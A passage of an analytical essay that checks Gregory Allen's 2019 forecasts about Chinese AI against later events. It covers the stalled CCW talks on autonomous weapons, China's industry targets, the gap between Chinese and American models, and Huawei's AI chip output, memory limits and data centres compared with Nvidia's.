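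The proposal failed on the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how its wording was weakened. The treaty's supporters first gave up a binding "protocol" for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

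States therefore agreed to draft an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. ABC News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty.

Løvold and the activists in the ABC News story blame Russia and the United States, and CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) adds Israel as an opponent. Neither Løvold's article nor the ABC News story mentions China. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty but has no obvious reason to avoid criticizing China.

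China's absence from these accounts is weak evidence that it supports a treaty. When decisions need consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet if another is certain to block it, and Russia had been obstructing the conference since the first day, when it held up the agenda. The outcome also closely fits China's stated policy, since the talks stay in the CCW, every state keeps its veto, and a binding agreement is put off until conditions mature. The published accounts don't show whether China was content to let Russia take the blame or would have accepted stronger language.

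China has kept supporting the process, though in ways that did not require it to give up any weapons. At the GGE's final session, which opened on 31 August, the chair thanked China and five other countries for paying for ten delegates to attend, according to the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). At the United Nations on 8 October, a senior Chinese official, Sun Xiaobo, called for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

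### Talks outside Geneva

The summits on responsible military AI produce political declarations rather than treaties, and China's support for these declarations has weakened. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain.

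Direct talks with the United States are a better test of the warnings Allen heard in 2018, because officials then were worried about misperception and escalation, risks that two militaries can reduce without a treaty. In 2022, after leaving the Pentagon, Allen wrote that China's military did not want to talk about AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with what PLA scholars had told him in Beijing four years earlier. But this is one side's account, and Beijing often restricts military contacts because of unrelated disputes, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The scholars may also have been sincere but had no influence over the officers who decide whether to hold talks.

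China made its clearest commitment on 16 November 2024 in Lima, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. The promise was probably easy for China, since a leadership that insists on central control of its armed forces is unlikely to want a machine deciding on nuclear war. The two presidents did not set up a way to check compliance, and their statement did not cover drones and other conventional weapons, where a promise of human control would have constrained the PLA much more.

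## The forecasts for China's AI industry and chips

Allen relied heavily on the Tsinghua survey for his account of China's AI industry. Its researchers ranked China first in the world for AI papers, highly cited AI papers, patents and venture capital, and second for the number of AI companies and the size of its AI workforce. They described a race of "two giants", China and the United States. Allen agreed, with caveats, that China belonged in the top group.

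One caveat was that China had few top AI specialists. The survey counted 18,232 AI specialists in China and 28,536 in the United States. Only 977 of those in China (about 5 per cent) ranked as top talent, compared with 5,518 (about 19 per cent) in the United States. China placed eighth in the world by number of top specialists. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee thought this mattered little, because the field had entered an age of implementation in which many competent engineers would matter more than a few brilliant ones. Many of the people Allen met in China disagreed.

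Software was another weak point. AI developers build on frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for training and running models, and none of the most popular ones came from China. SenseTime had worked hard on its own framework, Parrots, but no Chinese computer scientist Allen met outside the company had heard of it. China also had no major designer of advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers used. Nvidia designed most of them in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them.

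Jeffrey Ding argued in 2019 that the usual measures overstated China's strength. In his testimony, CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, he broke down the "fuzzy concept" of national AI capability by research inputs and outputs, by layers of the industry from foundations to applications, and by branches of AI such as computer vision. He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States, which kept structural advantages. China ranked first in the Tsinghua survey mostly on measures of quantity, such as patent counts, which give trivial and important patents equal weight. The Center for Data Innovation also ranked the United States first and China second across six categories of measures. When the results were adjusted for the size of the labour force, China fell to third, behind the European Union.

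Allen had listed many of the same weaknesses as Ding, so they disagreed less about the facts than about how much the weaknesses mattered. Allen expected the gaps to close. Ding treated chips and frameworks as the foundation, where a weakness can hold back everything companies build on top.

### The five-year forecast

Allen forecast that within five years, by early 2024, China would probably have a defensible advantage in many AI application markets and would at least have narrowed the gap with foreign firms in many kinds of chip, unless China suffered a major economic crisis or the United States made a major policy change to increase competitiveness.

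The first half of the forecast had mostly not come true by the deadline. Chinese companies were strong in consumer drones and surveillance cameras, but DJI already had 74 per cent of the consumer drone market when Allen wrote, so this was hardly a gain. China's main success abroad was TikTok, which depends on AI to choose videos. Allen's report does not mention TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In April 2024, an American law ordering the app's sale showed that its position was not very defensible. American companies were well ahead in chatbots, the most important new market, though Chinese chatbots held their home market, where OpenAI did not offer its service.

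The half of the forecast about semiconductors held up better. Chinese firms gained ground in flash memory and in chips that use older manufacturing processes, enough to meet the forecast's "many" segments, but they did not clearly gain in the most advanced manufacturing. When Allen wrote, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was just introducing 14-nanometre (nm) production, five years after Intel and Samsung. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, five years after TSMC had made one for Huawei, so SMIC's lag had neither grown nor shrunk.

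Allen was too optimistic about China's access to chipmaking equipment. He knew that no Chinese company could make the machines for 7 nm production, but he thought the size of China's market gave it leverage over foreign suppliers, and he cited European deals to sell China such machines. The best known was SMIC's order from the Dutch company ASML for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, but the Dutch government never allowed the export. Analysts at CSET understood the situation better, identifying lithography as a key constraint on China because only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the essential machines. They thought coordinated export controls could keep China dependent on imported chips.

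American export controls do not excuse the misses, because Allen's exception was for a change in policy "to increase competitiveness". In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. This was a major change in policy, but its aim was to deny China technology. Allen had distinguished between the two aims in his conclusion, where he told American leaders that they had better tools for raising their own country's competitiveness than for influencing China's, and that they should prioritise accordingly. He had also seen earlier restrictions, on ZTE and on Chinese supercomputing centres, and thought they had mainly strengthened China's resolve to become self-reliant.

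The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which gave about $52 billion to the American semiconductor industry, fits the exception much better. But few of the factories it paid for were running by early 2024, so it explains almost nothing about China's results. The October 2022 controls don't explain much of the chatbot gap in early 2024 either, because Nvidia kept selling China slightly weakened chips until the US tightened the rules a year later. China also didn't have the kind of economic crisis Allen seems to have meant, although its property slump was severe and Beijing's own crackdown on internet companies hurt the sector. American companies were simply first with large language models, which few people in 2019 expected to matter so much.

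The forecast about application markets looks better now than it did at its deadline. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI widely and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is less clear that this lead is "defensible", since a customer who downloads a free model can replace it with another.

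### The state's targets

On paper, the Chinese state has done better than Allen's forecast. The AIDP called for a core AI industry above 150 billion yuan by 2020 and above 400 billion by 2025. For 2020, the consultancy iResearch put the core industry at about 150 billion yuan, just enough to meet the goal, while the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted about 300 billion for the AI industry, twice the goal. The industry ministry reported about 500 billion yuan in 2023, which passed the 2025 goal two years early. Its figure for 2025, more than 1.2 trillion, already exceeds the goal for 2030.

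These numbers are weak evidence because the boundary between "core" and "related" industries is so loose. AI also became part of ordinary software after 2022, so more companies could call themselves AI companies without changing their products much. The government both sets the targets and publishes the count. China's AI industry has surely grown fast, but these totals don't show how much of the growth is relabelling.

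The plan's technical goal for 2025, a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications", was modest, and China's drones and open-weight models are enough to meet it. The 2030 goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation is much harder, because it depends on having the best models and the computing power they need.

### The best models and who makes them

*US vs China*, a website that cites Stanford's AI Index, puts the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones at 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The 2.7-point figure seems to come from Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the 2023 range from exam-style tests. If so, they use different scales and can't show how much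 the lead shrank. Votes also understate differences on hard problems, because most people ask questions that any good model can answer.

The gap is larger when measured in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, which is a big difference in ability at the 2026 pace of progress. Chinese models are still very capable. In a controlled test, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

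Some of this ability comes from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, helps a lab follow closely behind a leader but is less useful for overtaking one. A gap of a few months therefore doesn't mean that Chinese labs could keep up the same pace on their own.

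Most of the companies now leading China's AI industry are not the ones the government picked. In 2018 it named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as its "AI Champions". SenseTime executives told Allen that the title gave them a privileged role in setting technical standards and was meant to reassure them that state-owned companies would not compete with them. Of the five, Alibaba has the best claim to being a leader today, because of its Qwen models. DeepSeek did not exist in 2018. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, and notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025.

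SenseTime, which Allen discussed at length, was a leader in computer vision, but the field's main focus shifted to language. This counts against the government's list, but the rise of newcomers fits Allen's view that technology entrepreneurs were one of China's major strengths.

### The argument about AI chips

Allen's most original forecast concerned chips. He noted that computing power often limits what AI can do, because training on large datasets and generating artificial data both need enormous amounts of calculation. He therefore expected competition to centre on semiconductors, an idea he credited to the researcher Tim Hwang. He thought China had an opening because specialised AI chips do not need the newest manufacturing process, and China had older processes and good chip designers.

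Allen was right about semiconductors, which have been at the centre of the US-China rivalry since 2022. In later Senate testimony, he called the disparity in computing resources "almost certainly the largest single advantage" that the United States has over China.

The argument goes wrong in its claim about older processes. Allen's main example was Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm chip that Google described in 2017 as 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs and 30 to 80 times more power-efficient. But the GPU in Google's comparison, Nvidia's K80, was also a 28 nm chip. The comparison therefore showed the value of specialised design, but did not test whether a chip made on an old process can beat one made on a new process. Nvidia soon replied that its newer P40, a 16 nm chip, was about twice as fast as the TPU.

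The first TPU also could not train models. It could only run finished ones, a task called inference, which applies a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights, to each input. Google's engineers found that slow memory limited even this chip's speed, and calculated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled it. A Chinese reader of that paper might have taken this as a warning about the importance of fast memory.

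Specialisation is also an advantage only while rivals lack it, and Nvidia was already adding circuits for AI calculations to its GPUs in 2017. Once Nvidia's chips were specialised too, having the better manufacturing process was an advantage again.

### What training came to need

Training means finding the weights. The chips run a piece of text through the model, measure the error, work backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjust all the weights. They repeat this over trillions of words. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so tens of thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange results.

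A more advanced process packs more transistors into the same area, so each chip can calculate more. SMIC's best process in mass production, a version of 7 nm, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research group Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. A designer can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect, so more of the output is wasted.

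The processor also needs data fast enough to keep working. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it from a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, connected by thousands of tiny wires. HBM is difficult to make, and China's versions are two generations behind.

Huawei is strong at linking chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so that they work almost like one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that having five times as many chips more than made up for each being a third as powerful as Nvidia's. The drawback is that this approach requires many more chips, which China is short of.

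### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The full Epoch AI analysis gives these figures, some in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
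| Their computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, at 4-bit precision | 2 quadrillion operations per second (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 4 terabytes per second (950DT version) | 8 terabytes per second |

The production figures are estimates, but across Epoch AI's range Huawei's output is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's position, because Nvidia's better software gets more out of each chip.

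Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough to make millions of Ascend processor dies a month. SMIC could therefore support far more chips than Huawei ships, but Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. One version of the Ascend 950 does without HBM for this reason. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, when the model reads a prompt, because slow memory slows the chip less at that stage. This is the kind of clever specialisation that Allen had in mind, but its use is narrow.

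China is further from self-sufficiency in AI chips than production figures suggest. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of such parts. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

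China's goal of making 80 per cent of the chips it consumes is not due until 2030. Allen cited the Chinese industry association's expectation that the domestic share would rise from 29 per cent in 2014 to 49 per cent by the end of 2019. IC Insights, an American research firm, put the share at only about 17 per cent in 2021, even counting foreign-owned factories in China. The two organisations evidently measured different things. China could still come close in older kinds of chip, but 80 per cent of all chips by 2030 looks very unlikely.

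Allen's forecast did hold up as a forecast about sales, though. By September 2026, Huawei had shelved the global launch of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). But customers are buying Huawei's chips because export controls have kept Nvidia's best ones out of China, not because an old process turned out to be good enough. If Washington relaxed the controls, the shortage could ease quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

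### Computing power in use

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows roughly how much computing capacity these chips provide together. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips filled them. They put the capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent. Another building should bring Horinger to about 104,000 by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

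National figures show the same pattern as this one site. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amount rented at about one million H100 equivalents in 2026. That is more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make this year would provide, and it helps explain how Chinese models stay so close to American ones with so little hardware at home.

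DeepSeek provides the best evidence that Huawei's chips work well in practice. On 1 December 2026 it published figures for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware, which was already handling substantial customer traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system typically began to answer in about 0.3 seconds, although the prompts averaged 98,000 tokens (pieces of words). Most of that text was already in its cache, which made the task easier. DeepSeek also gave away the software, which helps close the framework gap that Allen described. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Chu (2026) explains that developers had long tuned such software to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so Huawei had to adapt it at great cost.

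But this is inference, which the first TPU also did. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. That preference may be weakening. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible and whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei hardware. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train a large model, though probably at a higher cost than Nvidia's.
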